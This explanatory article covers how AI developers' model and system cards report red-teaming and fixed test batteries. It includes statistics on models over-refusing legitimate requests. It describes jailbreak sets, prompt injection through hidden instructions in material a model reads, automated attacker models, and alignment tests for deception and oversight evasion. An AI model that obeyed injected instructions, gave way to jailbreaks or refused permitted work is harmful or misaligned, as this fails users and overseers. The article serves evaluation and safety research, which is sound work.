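# Red-teaming and structured test batteries for large language models as reported in model cards

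## Model cards, system cards and the tests they report

A model card is a document that a developer publishes with an AI model to explain what the model is for, how the developer tested it and what the results were. Model cards for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have grown long and are often called "system cards" because they also cover the protections around the model and the decision to release it. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, treat the two names as interchangeable. They argue that publishing these documents gives the public some evidence for a developer's safety claims and lets outsiders scrutinise the methods behind those claims. Some laws now require such documents.

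The safety pages of a card report two kinds of test. For a test battery, the testers write a fixed set of prompts in advance, sort them by category and score the model's answers by a stated rule. In red-teaming, people or other models actively search for failures and choose what to try as they go. A percentage in a card means little unless the reader knows which kind of test produced it and whether the model's protections were switched on.

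### From model card to system card

The original model card was much shorter. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released machine-learning model come with a record of one or two pages. The group, most of whom worked at Google, objected that developers released models with almost no account of where they failed, so the people affected discovered the failures first. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face-recognition systems could not detect her face; she and others went on to show that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Mitchell and colleagues pointed to older industries that had also been late to discover such failures. Car makers introduced crash-test dummies with typical female proportions only after researchers found that women suffered more serious head injuries in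 side impacts.

Mitchell and colleagues' card has nine headings: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. The main ones are "factors", where the developer names the groups and conditions across which performance might vary (age, gender, skin type, lighting, camera), and "quantitative analyses", where the developer reports results separately for each group and for combinations of groups. Mitchell and colleagues filled in two cards as examples. The first covers a program that detects smiles in photographs. When the program reported a smile, it was wrong more often for older men than for any other group. The second covers a program that scores comments for toxicity. An early version did badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and a later version did better.

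The tests in "Model Cards for Model Reporting" check whether a model's errors fall evenly across groups, without anyone trying to make the model fail. They use a standard set of celebrity photographs for the smile detector and sentences built from templates for the toxicity rater. "Model Cards for Model Reporting" recommends including challenging cases in evaluation data, but it mentions "adversarial testing" only near the end, as a separate tool that could accompany the card, along with outside audits and user feedback. It also warns that a card's value depends on the integrity of whoever writes it. This warning still applies because developers run most of the tests on their own models.

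A language model can go wrong in more ways than a smile detector because it writes text on any subject for anyone who asks. Its developer therefore also has to find out what a determined person can get it to write. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, released with GPT-4 in March 2023, focuses on that problem. In a footnote, OpenAI credits earlier work on both model cards and system cards, and explains that it uses the second term because the analysis often covers the whole system, including usage policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse, whereas Mitchell's card described a model.

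The card ran to about sixty pages and covered twelve areas of risk, including weapons, cybersecurity, disinformation, privacy and overreliance. Starting in August 2022, OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts for open-ended testing of the model, in fields from chemistry and nuclear risk to law and education. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) thanks about forty testers by name and adds that taking part did not mean endorsing OpenAI's plans. OpenAI also built what it called quantitative evaluations, in which classifiers and human analysts labelled the model's answers to prompts aimed at drawing out hate speech, self-harm advice or illicit advice. It did this partly because a fixed set of prompts lets a developer compare successive versions of a model quickly. OpenAI judged the protections it had examined to be limited and in some cases brittle.

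### Inside a current card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the language model Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July 2026, is more than 190 pages long and is a fair example of current system cards.

The Opus 5 system card opens with catastrophic risk. Under its published Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic checks its models against thresholds for dangerous abilities. A model reaches the CB-1 threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training who want to make and use known chemical or biological weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-class specialists whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon of this kind. The tests consist of long virology tasks, questions about laboratory images and problems in designing biological sequences. Anthropic ran only automated tests and skipped expert red-teaming and trials with human participants, reasoning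 that Opus 5 does not exceed the capabilities of an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5. Another threshold concerns the automation of AI research. Recent models pass nearly all of the old task suite for this threshold, so the suite is no longer informative, and Anthropic relies mostly on its staff's daily experience of working with the model.

The cyber section reports how far the model gets towards a working attack when testers give it flawed software. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, also tested the model on simulated break-ins to small networks. The section also covers testers' attempts to get past the classifiers that are supposed to block such work for ordinary users.

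The harmful-request tests come next, with prompts that span 16 policy areas and seven languages. Some prompts are plainly harmful, while others only sound sensitive and deserve an answer, and Anthropic counts refusing the latter as an error too. Other tests use longer conversations in which a simulated user gradually moves towards something harmful, and separate tests cover child safety, suicide, disordered eating and elections. A small part of the section addresses Mitchell's original concern with a question set that checks whether a model's answers about people rely on stereotypes of age, race, gender or disability.

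The section on agents covers models that act through tools, by running code or clicking through web pages. Testers check whether the model will carry out malicious requests and whether prompt injection can divert it from its user's task. Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material the model reads, such as an email it has to summarise.

In much of the alignment section, by contrast, nobody asks the model for anything harmful. Anthropic looked for deception, attempts to get around oversight, and reckless action on the model's own initiative. Its staff generated tens of thousands of test transcripts, had another model summarise roughly 1.5 million training episodes, and monitored how Opus 5 behaved when employees used it. The remaining pages, about seventy, cover the model's welfare and its ordinary abilities in coding, mathematics and office work.

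### Red-teaming and the fixed battery

The term "red-teaming" comes from American war games of the Cold War, in which a Blue Team played the home side and a Red Team played the Soviet Union or another adversary. In 1984 the US Navy set up a unit called Red Cell to stage attacks on its own bases. Computer security adopted the term for hired intruders who break into a client's network and report how they did it. In each case the red team takes an enemy's point of view and chooses how to attack its target.

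AI developers use the term "red-teaming" loosely. In 2023 OpenAI applied it "informally" to a mixture of stress testing, boundary testing and red-teaming proper, and said in a footnote that it was working towards clearer terms, in part to avoid "false assurances". A US executive order of the same year, quoted in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), defined the practice as a "structured testing effort" to find an AI system's flaws and weak points. That wording is broad enough to include running a list of prompts and recording the results in a spreadsheet. The order adds that dedicated teams using adversarial methods "most often" do the testing, but its definition does not require them.

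Current cards also use the term "red teaming" loosely. Under the heading "External Red Teaming", Anthropic reports results on 1,130 prompt-injection attacks that it selected from those found by participants in a red-teaming exercise. But the list was fixed before Opus 5 was tested on it, and nobody adjusted the attacks to the model's answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a comparable set of jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model give help that it was trained to refuse. Attacker models wrote them against earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI labels this set "static" and reports it separately from its tests with attackers who adapt to the model's responses, which makes the results much easier to interpret.

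Anthropic used both a test battery and red-teaming to check whether a model would help with cyberattacks. For the battery, it wrote 61 requests that break its rules, such as requests for malicious software, put each to the model ten times and measured the share refused. The requests did not change in response to the model's answers. For the red-teaming, it had a second language model play a human attacker with a concrete goal, such as locking a victim's files for ransom, in a sealed-off test environment. The attacker could call on the tested model up to 400 times, was told when a protection blocked it, and could return to an earlier point to try another approach. An automatic check then established whether it had reached the goal. Human testers from an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, also spent roughly 100 hours attacking the same protections.

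Many tests fall between a structured battery and red-teaming. In Anthropic's new test on elections, policy experts decide who the simulated user is, what that user wants and which tactics to use, and a language model improvises the messages, pressing a little harder each time. Twelve scenarios, run ten times each, give 120 conversations. Because the test is partly a battery and partly red-teaming, it is safer to ask how much freedom the simulated user had to abandon a failing tactic. That freedom seems to have been limited here, since the experts wrote the tactics beforehand.

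### The model, its safeguards and its abilities

The two cyber tests also differ in whether the model was protected, which affects what their results mean. Anthropic ran the 61 requests on the model without the extra protections that may be present when customers use it. The attacker with 400 calls faced the protected system, in which a detector monitors the model's internal activity and passes anything suspicious to a separate classifier that can block the exchange. Protections like these, which are added around the model and are separate from its training, are called safeguards.

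OpenAI runs its standard harmful-request tests without system-level safeguards to make sure that the model's underlying behaviour meets its safety bar, and it notes that its jailbreak results therefore measure only one of several layers. A poor result on such a test does not show that an ordinary user could get the harmful answer, because a classifier might have blocked it. A good result for the whole system, meanwhile, may hide a model that complies with harmful requests, in which case safety depends on the classifier. For prompt injection, Anthropic reports results with and without safeguards side by side, so readers can see how much the model and the safeguards each contribute.

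Even the instructions given to a model can count as part of the system. Anthropic reports most of its harmful-request results both for the model as outside developers reach it, with no standing instructions, and for its own chat product, where a hidden introductory text tells the model how to handle sensitive subjects. The card also seems to use the word "safeguards" in two senses. In the introduction, Anthropic describes a "helpful-only" version of the model as having no safeguards, which seems to include the training that teaches a model to refuse. At the start of the harmful-request section, the word means the detectors and monitoring outside the model. Readers therefore need to check the conditions of each test.

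That helpful-only version exists because a refusal doesn't show whether a model is able to do harm. If a fully trained model declines to run a covert political campaign on social media, for example, testers don't learn how well it could have run one. Anthropic therefore gave this task to the helpful-only version, in a simulated set of social networks where accounts get banned and the client changes the objective halfway through, and scored how well it ran the campaign. It also gave the task to the fully trained model, which refused. The helpful-only model's score indicates how much a malicious user would gain if the refusals ever failed. The fully trained model's result shows only that they held on this occasion, when nobody was trying very hard to break them.

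OpenAI made a similar comparison in 2023. It studied the version of GPT-4 it meant to release alongside an early version that followed instructions but had few protections, and used the early version as its guide to the underlying risks. It had considered using the raw model, before it was trained to follow instructions, but the experts found that version too awkward to use.

The distinction also affects how testers collect results. When Anthropic measures dangerous biological skills, it tests several versions of the model and reports the highest score to estimate the upper limit of the model's abilities. When it measures refusals, it reports a rate over many prompts. A high score is worrying on the virology tasks but is what the developer wants on the harmful-request tests.

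## How a fixed set of test prompts becomes a reported score

A test battery starts from the developer's rules. Anthropic publishes a Usage Policy that sets out what customers may not do with its models, and OpenAI has similar policies. Each company divides its rules into categories such as violent extremism, self-harm and illegal drugs, and collects prompts for each category. Testers then choose the test conditions, give the model the prompts, grade the answers and publish the share that passed.

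Because the developer sets the rules, the score measures how closely a model follows that developer's policy. If one company allows more detail about drugs than another, their percentages on that subject aren't comparable, even if both used the same prompts.

### Where the prompts come from

Staff can write prompts to match the policy or draw on what users have asked. For its election test, Anthropic assembled 300 prompts that break its policy and 300 that don't, all modelled on patterns in real use. Such prompts resemble what people type, but they can't cover a harm that nobody has yet attempted. When OpenAI tested the monitors that scan conversations for dangerous help with biology or hacking, it combined borderline cases from real traffic with conversations from its investigations team. It addressed this gap by adding synthetic examples of behaviour it had not yet seen in use.

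A large set of prompts can also come from a few ideas. Anthropic's test of political even-handedness has 1,350 pairs of prompts, made by combining each of 150 topics with nine kinds of task, such as writing a persuasive essay. The two prompts in a pair come from opposing political sides, and a Claude model checks whether the answers match in depth and quality.

Translating the prompts also multiplies the size of a test set. Anthropic runs its main harmful-request test in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. It publishes one combined figure, so a reader can't tell whether the model is weaker in Hindi than in English.

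### Settings, samples and arithmetic

Testers next decide which version of the product to test. As the previous section described, they choose whether to switch on the safeguards and whether to include a system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives the model before the user's first message. They also choose how much the model reasons. Current models can work through a problem in writing before they answer, and a developer can often turn this "thinking" up, down or off.

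OpenAI and Anthropic handle the reasoning setting differently. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for an August update to ChatGPT, gives safety results at the lowest reasoning setting, because most ChatGPT use happens there, and ability results at the highest, to find the upper limit. Anthropic combines results with thinking on and off when it tests Opus 5 through the API, which outside developers use. Its results for claude.ai, its own chat product, cover only thinking on, because Opus 5 always has thinking on there.

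A model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so testers often run each prompt more than once. In the election test, Opus 5 refused 0.17% of the legitimate prompts on the API. This was probably one refusal in 600 responses, since no whole number of refusals out of 300 prompts gives 0.17%. A total of 600 would fit running each prompt once with thinking on and once with it off.

A grader, often another language model, has to decide whether each answer passed before anyone can compute a percentage, and any mistakes it makes go into the score.

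### Why harmful and benign requests come in pairs

Anthropic's main test for Opus 5 has a set of harmful requests and a set of benign ones, which cover the same policy areas and languages. For the harmful requests, Anthropic reports the harmless response rate, the share of prompts where the answer did not help with the harm. The model can pass by refusing or by steering the user towards something safe. For the benign requests, Anthropic reports the over-refusal rate, the share that the model declined.

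| Model | Harmless responses, API | Harmless responses, claude.ai | Over-refusals, API | Over-refusals, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.65% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 98.51% | 0.01% | 0.49% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.46% | 98.79% | 0.35% | 0.55% |

A model could get a perfect score on the harmful requests by refusing everything, or on the benign ones by answering everything, so the two scores need to be read together. On claude.ai, Sonnet 5 gave the highest share of harmless responses of the four models but also refused the most legitimate requests. It would look like the best of the four to a reader who saw only the first result.

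The difference is larger in Anthropic's test of coding agents, which pairs 61 malicious requests with 61 legitimate ones, such as checking a website for security holes. Sonnet 5 refused 92.37% of the malicious requests and Opus 5 refused 89.00%. But Sonnet 5 helped with only 91.55% of the legitimate requests, failing to help with about one in twelve, while Opus 5 helped with 99.82%.

At the rates in the table, Opus 5 would give about 366 harmful answers to 10,000 harmful test prompts on the API and 146 on claude.ai. Out of 10,000 benign prompts, it would refuse 9 on the API and 47 on claude.ai. Anthropic credits the safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt for the better handling of harmful requests, and reported the same effect in a card from September 2026. The instructions may not explain the whole difference, since the claude.ai figures also leave out the runs with thinking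 off.

Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many sensitive but legitimate requests users send for each harmful one, and on how dangerous the harmful answers are. If that ratio is 100 to 1, moving to claude.ai would, at the rates above, cause about 17 needless refusals for each harmful answer it prevented.

An overall average also does not show where a model fails. On the API, Opus 5 scored slightly below recent models, and Anthropic traced most of the gap to illegal drugs and disordered eating. The model sometimes gave more practical detail than the situation justified, including numerical targets for a particular user in conversations about disordered eating. In several other areas, failures were concentrated in requests framed as fiction, role-play or a mock-up. The harmless response rate for child safety was 100%.

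### Over-refusal in biology and cybersecurity

Testing both harmful and benign prompts matters most in subjects where attackers and legitimate workers ask similar questions. OpenAI tests biology requests in three groups: severe, dual-use (useful for both research and harm) and benign. GPT-6 Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the severe prompts, up from 94.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of benign prompts not refused fell slightly, from 98.9% to 97.8%.

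SecureBio, an outside biosecurity organisation, found the same pattern on a different set of requests when it tested the two models with their safeguards switched on. According to OpenAI, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra allowed 95.3% of the benign requests, compared with 99% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI describes Astra in general as a "Pareto improvement", meaning that it handles harmful requests more safely without becoming less helpful on legitimate ones. The biology results are an exception, because they seem to show a real gain in safety with a modest loss of helpfulness to legitimate users. They also show how much a score depends on who chose the prompts. OpenAI's and SecureBio's sets both contain biology requests that a model ought to refuse, but SecureBio decided for itself which requests those were.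 It got 82.9%, compared with OpenAI's 99.8%, even though it tested a more heavily protected system.

Safeguards can block legitimate requests that the model would have helped with. To measure this for Opus 5, Anthropic sampled cybersecurity conversations with older models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones, such as those about fixing a known flaw. It then compared how often each model's classifiers blocked that work. The classifiers around Opus 5 blocked significantly less of it than those around Fable 5. A test of harmful requests run without safeguards would not have shown this difference.

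### Production Benchmarks: hard cases from real use

OpenAI built its main set of harmful-request prompts, the Production Benchmarks, around cases where its existing models "were not yet giving ideal responses". The conversations are typical of the challenging cases in real traffic. Testers run them without system-level safeguards. A model passes a case if nothing in its answer breaks OpenAI's policies, and in the Astra card this covers the model's actions as well as its text.

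In OpenAI's August 2026 results, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 99.7% of the cases on nonviolent crime, 93.4% on self-harm, 90.6% on extremism and 76.5% on gore. Astra, released a month later, matched or outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol across OpenAI's safety evaluations.

The model broke the rules in almost a quarter of the gore tests, but OpenAI warns against treating this as an everyday error rate because it filled the set with difficult cases. A related test gives some evidence that the warning is justified. In long conversations about self-harm with a simulated user, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.1%, significantly worse than the 96.7% of the model it replaced, yet OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable responses when it tried the new model with real users. OpenAI plans to investigate the mismatch, which could also mean that the live measurements missed something.

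Choosing prompts because earlier models struggled with them can also make a later model look slightly better even if it is no safer. Some of the earlier poor answers were probably bad luck, and the same model might have answered well on a second attempt. The effect is likely to be small when testers pick cases where the models fail consistently, but the card doesn't report how consistent the failures were.

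Some of the sets may also be small. The extremism score fell from 94.3% for the June version of ChatGPT's earlier model to 90.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a drop OpenAI did not count as statistically significant. Every score it published for that category matches a whole number of passes out of 53. If the set contains 53 conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol passed two fewer than the earlier model.

### A fixed set of jailbreaks

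Most harmful requests in an ordinary battery are worded plainly. OpenAI tests Astra against known tricks with its static set of jailbreaks, which attacker models such as GPT-Red wrote against earlier GPT models. The set covers biology, violence and cybersecurity. The score is the share of attacks in which the tested model refused to give unsafe help, again without production safeguards.

OpenAI trains its models against attacks of this kind, so Astra might have learned to resist one attacker's methods without becoming more robust in general. To check for this, OpenAI took half the prompts in each category from an attacker it had not used to produce training data. Its table combines the two halves into one figure per category, but readers can calculate the worst possible result on the unfamiliar half by assuming that all of Astra's failures happened there.

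| Category | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Astra's lowest possible score on the unfamiliar half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% | 94.6% |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | 98.2% | 96.4% |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.4% |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | 98.3% | 96.6% |
| Cybersecurity | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% | 83.0% |

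Even on the worst assumption, Astra resisted the unfamiliar attacker far more often than the older models resisted the set as a whole. This is good evidence that it learned more than the patterns of the attackers it trained against. It doesn't show how well Astra would resist a very different kind of attack, since both halves of the set came from automated attackers that targeted earlier GPT models.

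The comparison with the older models is much weaker evidence. The attackers aimed their attacks at those models, so the models' low scores were expected, as OpenAI points out. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary published on the blog LessWrong, describes Astra as the model that gets to "move last". A fairer comparison would give attackers the same time and freedom to work on Astra.

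Over-refusal can also inflate scores on this test. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller and cheaper model in the same family, scored between 73.0% and 89.3% on these jailbreaks, well above GPT-5.6 Sol in every category. But OpenAI notes that some of Luna's higher scores may come from a general tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. The jailbreak set has no benign prompts, so a high score could reflect either resistance to jailbreaks or over-refusal.

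### Public batteries

Outsiders can't rerun a test if the developer keeps the prompts to itself. Researchers have therefore published their own test batteries, which anyone can use to compare models from different companies.

XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues introduced in 2023, measures over-refusal. It has 250 safe prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. A model that reacts to alarming words will refuse many of the safe prompts. The set is small enough for a person to read every answer.

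HarmBench, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues published in 2024, lists 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 involving images. Most are goals for an attacker. A tester can give them to the model as plain requests, but the researchers designed the list so that different automated attacks could pursue the same goals and be scored by the same rule. A HarmBench result is therefore hard to interpret unless the report names the attack.

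AILuminate is a much larger battery from MLCommons, an industry consortium. Its first full version, released in December 2024, has more than 24,000 prompts in 12 hazard categories. MLCommons keeps part of the set hidden so that developers can't train on it. It reports results as a grade on a five-step scale from "poor" to "excellent", which is easy for buyers to use but hides differences between models with the same grade.

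The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, or BBQ, appears in many system cards. Alicia Parrish and colleagues published it in 2021 with more than 58,000 questions built from hand-written templates. Each question comes in two forms. In an example Anthropic gives, a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old meet the new members of a book club, and the model is asked which of the two was forgetful. The ambiguous form gives no further information, so the right answer is "unknown". The other form adds that the 22-year-old could not remember some names, so the model should pick the 22-year-old.

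BBQ produces an accuracy score for each form of question and a bias score, which is positive if the model's errors lean towards social stereotypes and negative if they lean away from them. Opus 5 got every ambiguous question right but only 81.6% of the questions with enough information, where its bias score was −2.00%. In one error that Anthropic describes, a passage stated that a family on welfare had skipped a parent–teacher meeting while a wealthy family attended, and the model said it couldn't tell which family was neglecting its children's education. Accuracy on the ambiguous questions does not measure this kind of error, in which the model avoids a stereotype by ignoring what the passage states. The error is similar to over-refusal but milder.

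### Saturation and harder tests

BBQ's ambiguous questions are now saturated, meaning that nearly every new model scores close to the maximum and the test no longer distinguishes between them. Harmful-request tests saturated earlier. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, another LessWrong commentary, called Anthropic's test saturated when Opus 4.5 gave harmless responses to 99.78% of the harmful requests. It then treated the benign requests as the real test because Opus 4.5 did worse on them than Claude Sonnet 4.5, refusing 0.23% compared with 0.05%.

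The score for Opus 5 is lower, at 96.34%, which makes the rate of harmful answers about 17 times higher. The test changed between the two cards, so the lower score does not by itself show that Anthropic's models have become much less safe. According to *Section 8*, an online summary of part of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic added a category for illegal and controlled substances, separated suicide from disordered eating and merged two child-safety categories. Mythos Preview scored 97.84%, about 1.4 points below Claude Opus 4.6.

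Drugs and disordered eating contributed most to Opus 5 scoring below other recent models, so the new category probably explains some of the fall since Opus 4.5. It can't explain the gap between Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 in the table above, because Anthropic reports both models on its current tests. Comparisons within one card are much safer than comparisons between cards. OpenAI gives the same advice about its own scores, because its policies, graders and prompts change over time.

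OpenAI used its Standard evaluations for harmful requests until they became "relatively saturated", then replaced them with the Production Benchmarks so that it could continue to measure progress. The new benchmarks may soon be saturated too. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* found only one category, gore, that Astra had not saturated.

Prompt-injection tests have had a similar history. In August 2026, OpenAI still reported a test of instructions hidden in connected services, on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 100%. In September, it dropped that test and another on search and function calls because recent models had saturated them. It now relies on newer automated attacks, and Astra already resists 99.99% of those in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions.

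Another response is to test longer conversations. On child safety, Opus 5 responded appropriately to every harmful request sent on its own, but behaved appropriately throughout only 86% of the longer conversations on the API. A score close to 100% may therefore mean that the prompts have become too easy and the problem remains.

### What a fixed set does well

A fixed set of prompts is most useful for comparing versions of the same product. Testers can give each new version the same prompts under the same conditions, so any large change in the score must come from the model or from chance. Rerunning the set needs only computing time and a grader, whereas human red-teamers have to start their search again with each model.

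In OpenAI's repeated tests of ChatGPT's default models in 2026, the share of safe responses on self-harm rose from 84.4% in the first version of GPT-5.5 Instant to 87.5% in the May update and 93.7% in June, and stayed at about that level in GPT-5.6 Sol. On sexual content, it rose from 83.6% to 98.9% in May, then fell to 97.0% in June and 91.4% in GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI still released GPT-5.6 Sol, but it pointed out the decline and added a safeguard to stop graphic erotic content from reaching users. If OpenAI hadn't repeated the test, it might not have noticed the decline until after users did.

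Developers call this kind of check regression testing, because it is used to catch old faults that have come back. A saturated test can still serve this purpose. A score of 99.9% is little help in telling which of two good models is safer, but a sudden fall to 95% would be a clear sign that something had gone wrong in training.

Regression tests cover only faults that someone has already found. OpenAI tested Astra together with its safeguards by rerunning old jailbreaks, and found no material regressions. OpenAI then searched for new techniques, and some of the jailbreaks it found got the model to help develop working cyberattacks. It added protections against these jailbreaks before publishing the card.

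## How answers are graded

A score depends on the prompts, the rule for passing, and the grader, so the same answer can pass one test and fail another. Graders also make mistakes, and their error rates can be higher than the failure rates that developers now report.

### What counts as a pass

The strictest rule requires the model to refuse. Refusals are easy to recognise, but the rule fails some good answers. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) explains why OpenAI moved away from it. Models trained to refuse had learned to react to the user's apparent intent. One of them, o3, refused a question about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance when the wording sounded malicious, but answered it fully when it read like an engineering problem.

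Anthropic's harmless response rate is more permissive, since safe redirection also counts as a pass. Under OpenAI's "safe completion" rule, a partial answer passes if its content stays within OpenAI's policy. For crime, that now depends on whether the answer would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action". A broad overview of how car thieves work is acceptable, but a practical guide isn't. If the user says they intend harm, the model should decline, even if the policy would otherwise allow the information.

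In other tests, answers are graded only on whether they would help someone do harm. When OpenAI tested Astra with adaptive attackers, it scored answers on whether they could "meaningfully facilitate" the harmful request.

These rules can lead to opposite verdicts on the same answer. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, describe a model that agreed to explain how to make a bomb and then gave a recipe for a sauce. The answer fails if the rule requires a refusal, but passes if the rule is only that nobody could use the answer to do harm. Hacking instructions that don't work are a harder case. They count as harmful under Wan and colleagues' own labelling criterion, because for severe requests it is enough that the model agrees and offers steps. A tester who cared only about real help to an attacker would pass them. The same broad overview of car theft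 breaks OpenAI's policy if the user announces a plan to steal a car, although it gives the thief little that isn't common knowledge.

A pass rate also counts all failures equally. Yuan and colleagues had a model grade the severity of unsafe answers to biology prompts. Among o3's unsafe answers, 42.7% carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5 Thinking. If the two models had failed equally often, o3 would still have produced almost three times as many answers at those risk levels.

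### Keyword rules, classifiers, people and models

A keyword rule searches the answer for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts the answer as harmful if it finds none. It takes almost no computation and always gives the same verdict on the same answer, but it would count both a sauce recipe and a bomb recipe as harmful if neither contained a listed phrase. It can also miss harmful answers. The list of 37 phrases that Wan and colleagues tested includes "never" and "is not", so a harmful answer containing either would count as a refusal.

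A safety classifier is a model trained to sort text into types of harm, and it tends to miss harms outside those categories. OpenAI's Moderation tool, for example, has no category for misinformation. It is also given only the answer, not the request, and in tests by Wan and colleagues it flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs.

People are better at recognising jokes and context, but they can only judge what they know about. Wan and colleagues point out that an annotator who can program can check whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country as plausible. Human grading is also too slow for tests with tens of thousands of answers.

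Most large tests use a language model to grade responses according to written instructions, often called a rubric. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a test of requests related to national security and public safety, has a detailed rubric. Experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions for each harmful prompt, and three models from different companies answer them about the tested model's response. The risk score is the share of questions to which most graders answer yes, so a partly harmful response gets a partial score. A fourth model checks whether the tested model refused the matching benign prompts.

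Specific questions leave a grader less room for error, but they don't guarantee reliability. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that model graders became less accurate when the attack, the tested model or the type of harm changed. For example, attacks can produce garbled answers unlike the text used to check the grader. This is a particular problem for system cards because each one reports on a new model.

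Developers can check a model grader's results against human judgments. Yuan and colleagues gave outside reviewers 2,000 prompts with answers from o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, and three to five people judged each comparison. The reviewers rated 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's answers safe and 85% of o3's. The model grader also rated GPT-5 Thinking safer, so this is good evidence that the improvement was not just an artifact of the grader. But the reviewers hadn't seen OpenAI's policy, so their ratings didn't measure how often the grader misapplied it.

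### Eight graders on the same answers

Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 research papers on red-teaming and found that only five developed their own definition of harm. Another 23 gave no definition, and most of the rest took one from earlier work or left it to the grader.

To find out how much this matters, the group ran different graders on the same answers. It tried two kinds of attack on two older Meta models, Llama 2 and Llama 3, using 520 harmful requests from a public set, which produced 2,080 answers. One attack searches automatically for text to add to the prompt, and the other alters the model's internal workings. The first author labelled the 1,040 answers from the prompt-based attack by hand and found 48 harmful ones.

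| Grader | Attack success, Llama 2 | Attack success, Llama 3 | Harmful answers missed (of 48) | False alarms (of 992) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% | – | – |
| Keyword rule | 6.7% | 6.3% | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 (classifier) | 6.7% | 5.8% | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation (classifier) | 3.5% | 7.7% | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, scale, no stated criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 16 | 16 |
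| GPT-4o, yes or no, no stated criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10 | 12 |
| GPT-4o, scale, stated criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 7 | 24 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, stated criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 9 | 8 |

All eight graders gave the same verdict on 928 of the 1,040 answers, but in most of these the attack had clearly failed. The graders split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 harmful answers.

A grader can also report the right overall rate while misjudging individual answers. GPT-4o, given a harm scale of 1 to 5 but no stated criteria, missed a third of the harmful answers but raised as many false alarms, so its overall rate matched the human one. A developer who compared only the two rates would not have seen these errors. The grader's result also depended heavily on the cutoff. Counting scores of 3 or more gave a success rate of 4.6%, while counting only scores of 5 gave 1.3%.

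The choice of grader changed which model looked safer. The human labels showed little difference between Llama 2 and Llama 3. The HarmBench classifier made Llama 2 look more than twice as vulnerable, mainly because it missed Llama 3's harmful answers to requests for misinformation. OpenAI Moderation made Llama 3 look more than twice as vulnerable, largely because it flagged that model's refusals. Only the Moderation result remained statistically significant after the group corrected for multiple comparisons.

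Some of these disagreements come from different definitions of harm. When Llama 3 answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates, two classifiers flagged it for violence, while the HarmBench classifier and one of the GPT-4o graders treated it as parody. The human labels come from one person applying one criterion, so another annotator's labels would probably give somewhat different counts of misses and false alarms.

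Large differences remained when the grader changed. With all eight graders, the attack on the model's internal workings had a success rate between 58 and 91 percentage points higher than the prompt-based attack. A gap of two or three points between models is much less reliable.

### Working out the effect of grader errors

False alarms matter most when harmful answers are rare. For example, a model might fail on 1% of prompts, while its grader catches 90% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of the good ones. These error rates are realistic, because Llama Guard 3 caught 94% of harmful answers and wrongly flagged 2% of good ones in Wan and colleagues' test.

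Out of 10,000 answers, 100 are harmful and the grader catches 90 of them. It also flags 198 of the 9,900 good answers. The measured failure rate is therefore 288 in 10,000, or 2.88%, almost three times the true rate, and more than two-thirds of the flagged answers are fine. In general:

measured rate = catch rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows, solving this equation for the true rate gives the correction:

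true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this is (0.0288 − 0.02) ÷ (0.90 − 0.02), or 0.0088 ÷ 0.88, which recovers the true rate of 1%.

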